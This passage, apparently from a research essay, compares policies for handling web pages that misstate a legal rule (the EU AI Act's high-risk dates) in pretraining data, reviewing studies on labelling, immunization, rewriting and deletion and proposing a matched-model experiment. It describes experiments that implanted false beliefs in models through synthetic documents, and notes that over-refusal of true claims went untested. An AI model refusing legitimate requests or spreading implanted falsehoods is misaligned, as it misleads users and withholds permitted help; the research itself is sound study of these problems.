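The five filters in the experiments select pages by language, repetition or style, so r is probably close to 1 for most legal errors. The results are strong evidence that discarding clumsy text wastes information, but weak evidence against a filter that can detect false statements, because Mohri and colleagues did not test one.

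### Four policies for one wrong date

A developer who finds documents with a wrong date can keep them, delete them, label them as false or correct the text. These options can be compared roughly using the earlier example, in which 70 of 100 documents give the old date for the high-risk rules and 30 give the new one. Suppose a checking model compares each document with Article 113 and flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It flags 59 documents, of which 56 are wrong.

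| Policy | Wrong pages | Right pages | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Delete the flagged pages | 14 | 27 | 34% |
| Label them, if the model learns nothing from labelled pages | 14 | 27 | 34% |
| Label them, if the model ignores the labels | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Keep everything and add 70 correct pages | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Rewrite the flagged pages, with errors in 9% of them | 19 | 81 | 19% |

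Rewriting does best here because it turns most of the wrong pages into right ones. It would remain better than deletion unless more than about a third of the rewritten pages were wrong. All the rates are assumptions except the 9%, which comes from an audit of rewritten medical pages.

Keeping everything requires no extra preparation and preserves every viewpoint and local detail, but it leaves the share of false statements at 70%. False statements also have to be deleted before pretraining, because leaving them out of later training did not undo their effect on Tian and Rizoiu's models.

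In law, deleting a superseded page may remove the best source on a case that the old rule still governs. In the German tests, models needed older versions of statutes to answer questions about such cases.

### Do models learn from a label that says "false"?

Labelling could in theory combine the advantages of keeping and deleting, since the page stays in the data but the model learns not to treat its false claims as true. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose a version called model immunization in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*. They paired 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with corrections from fact-checkers, and mixed them with 30,609 truthful questions and answers. They fine-tuned four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture.

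On average, the models' TruthfulQA scores rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and they rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%. The researchers also varied the share of false claims for one model, Mistral-7B.

| False claims in the training text | TruthfulQA | New false claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
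| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

The rejection test has a serious weakness because all 200 claims were false, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that models might refuse legitimate requests but don't report testing for this. This matters for law, where a true statement such as "the EU postponed its high-risk AI rules after they became law" can sound like a rumor. Raza and colleagues also compared the trained models only with the originals, so some of the improvement may come from the truthful questions and answers.

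The ability to reject false claims carried over only partly to other subjects. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of false health claims but only 61.8% of false political ones. A developer therefore cannot assume that training on well-known myths would teach a model to reject a misreading of Article 113.

Immunization also teaches a model how to respond to a false claim, while pretraining on a labelled web page teaches it to predict the page, including the false sentences. Slocum and colleagues tested something closer to labelled pretraining. At the top of every false document in their training set, they labelled it as synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. Another version of the label also listed the document's untrue parts.

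The notices weakened belief in absurd claims, such as a false law of gravity, but had little or no effect on plausible ones. Two of the plausible claims were about governance. One was that Kansas voters narrowly passed an abortion amendment in 2022, when they had rejected it. The other was that a US drug approval was unanimous, when it was controversial. The results for these two claims are not reported separately.

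When Slocum and colleagues asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models cited the notices and identified the documents as false. The models evidently made little use of this ability during training. A more eye-catching notice, which said the document came from "Makebelievistan", worked no better.

One method did prevent false beliefs. The researchers put the false claims into chats, with an instruction that said the claims were false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the claims. The same instruction worked only partly on documents, so it isn't an easy fix for web pages.

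These experiments further trained a finished model on tens of thousands of documents that all supported the same falsehood. A few labelled pages among many correct ones might do less harm. Still, the result suggests that a model may not treat a label the way a reader would.

In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' random-tag experiment, the model learned to discount a tag with a record of marking wrong definitions. Slocum and colleagues' notice had no such record, because the other training documents did not contradict the claims beneath it. A developer could give a label such a record by attaching it to thousands of false claims and including the correct version of each elsewhere in the training text.

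Developers could also leave the false sentence out of the loss, as they have done with site names. The model would then read the false sentence but learn to predict only the label and the correction. No evidence from legal text supports either idea. Both need the same checking model as deletion, and a label that is right today becomes wrong if legislators change the rule again.

### Rewriting can add its own errors

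The best measured error rate for rewritten pages comes from medicine. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes a collection of French medical web pages that a language model rewrote in a denser, more technical style. An AI judge compared 501 rewritten pages with the originals.

| Error | Share of rewritten pages |
|---|---|
| Invented facts | 9.0% |
| Changed relations between medical facts | 3.6% |
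| Altered negation | 1.6% |
| At least one of these | 10.4% |

The researchers checked every page that the judge flagged for invented facts and agreed with most of the flags. When the original page contained little usable information, the rewriting model sometimes made up a fluent patient history. It also turned cautious statements into confident ones and in one case reversed a prescribing guideline. In a legal text, the same kinds of errors could present a presumption as a ban or a proposal as a law in force.

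The rewrite adds details even in an example that the paper presents as preserving the medical content. The original is a story told in the voice of a newborn baby who has tubes everywhere. The rewritten clinical note specifies intubation and intravenous lines, and adds strict bed rest.

Answers that a model writes for training can be worse. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), an AI judge found clear factual errors in 11 of 40 synthetic training answers. The number rose to 16 when the judge included less certain errors, such as naming the wrong accreditation body. Because the sample is small, the true rate of clear errors could be anywhere from 16% to 43%.

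Developers can train a rewriting model to be more faithful. Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, rewarded a small model for improving a page's quality score while keeping its meaning, structure and approximate length:

reward = 3 × (quality gain) + (similar meaning) + (same structure) + (length within limit)

Each of the last three terms is 1 if the rewritten page passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. The resulting pages preserved 95% of the key points in the originals.

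For misstatements, however, faithfulness to the page is the wrong goal, because a faithful rewrite of a page with the old date keeps the old date. Rewriting may also make the error more likely to reach the training data, since 63.5% of the rewritten pages that passed Yu and Xiong's quality filter came from originals that had failed it. The test for similar meaning probably wouldn't catch a single changed date either. To correct misstatements of law, the reward would have to compare each claim with the primary source.

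Rewriting seems to help on general tests, despite the errors. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that adding rewritten pages raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 23.4% to 26.6% on one version of TruthfulQA, and from 51.3% to 54.3% on a set of knowledge tests. The added pages also gave the model more distinct text, which may account for some of the gain. The result also depends on the method. In Yu and Xiong's largest experiment, rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia lowered the average score from 35.4 to 34.0, while their own method raised it to as much as 36.7.

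The French team needed about 4,900 GPU-hours to rewrite some 14 million pages. At that rate, rewriting all the legal pages in the earlier example, 1% of 23.6 billion documents, would take about 83,000 GPU-hours, compared with 45,000 for labelling them. A developer who rewrote only the flagged pages would need far fewer.

### Adding official text and missing dates

Adding the official text costs far less and avoids the errors that rewriting can introduce, but it leaves the wrong pages in the data. To bring the false share in the example down from 70% to 10%, a developer would have to add 600 correct pages. Copies of Article 113 would work poorly, because a model learns to apply a fact better from varied documents. Correct text also doesn't guarantee that a model will get the details right, as the bushfire models showed when they gave wrong numbers of charges.

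If a page was correct when written but the rule has since changed, it would be better to state when the old rule applied than to replace it with the new one. For example, a 2025 article could be changed to say, "Until 27 July 2026, the AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems." That sentence will stay true, and it preserves the old rule for questions about earlier dates. If a developer just swaps in the new date, the article will contain something its author could not have known, and a model may learn the wrong history. Pages that were wrong when written need the correct rule instead.

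The evidence so far favors correcting pages about a provision when most of the text about it is wrong, and leaving other pages alone. Deletion is a reasonable fallback when a developer can detect errors but can't reliably correct them. Labels have the least support because they had little effect on models in the closest test. This ranking could easily change, since none of these studies applied the policies to legal text in pretraining.

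### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could compare the policies directly by pretraining matched models:

1. Choose 2,000 provisions from official registers, including many that legislators have amended, and record the correct answer for each period.
2. Collect web pages about them, and sort the statements into correct, superseded and wrong when written.
3. Divide the provisions at random into a treated half and a held-out half.
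4. Pretrain one model for each policy, applying the policy only to statements about the treated provisions. Use the same amount of text and the same ordinary web pages in every run.
5. Ask each model about both halves, with dates before and after the amendments.

The treated half would show whether a policy corrects the errors it targets, and the held-out half would reveal its wider effects. If labels taught a model to be more careful in general, its accuracy on the held-out provisions should rise. If deletion removed pages that also explained other rules, it should fall. The part of the effect that is specific to the treated facts is

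(T_policy − T_keep) − (H_policy − H_keep)

where T and H are accuracy on the treated and held-out halves. For example, if rewriting raised accuracy from 40% to 60% on the treated half and from 40% to 45% on the held-out half, 15 of the 20 points would be specific to the corrected facts.

The experiment also needs a control model trained after deleting the same number of legal pages at random, to separate the effect of removing errors from the effect of removing text. Tian and Rizoiu's anatomy experiment shows how a result can mislead without a matched control. Their model scored 8.0 points below the original on MMLU after training on the false claim about the spleen, but matched training on truthful text produced nearly the same drop.

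Testing one model size would not be enough, because Mohri and colleagues found that filtering helped their smallest models but held back larger ones. Small models also have trouble learning rare facts, and if they fail to learn them, every policy would appear equally useless. A pilot run should therefore confirm that a model trained only on correct legal pages can answer most of the questions.

The number of questions also matters. With 1,000 questions in each half and accuracy near 50%, chance alone could make two equally good models differ by about four percentage points. With 110 questions, the size of the AI Act benchmark, the difference could be about 13 points, enough to hide most of the effects researchers would be looking for.

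Some questions should present true claims that sound unlikely, so that a model can't do well by rejecting every claim. Others should ask for a short briefing or a decision, such as whether a company has to comply this year, because a model can give the right date and still fail to apply it. The computing required shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Mohri and colleagues' runs took a little over 20,000 GPU-hours in total, about a quarter of the estimate for rewriting every legal page in a large web collection.
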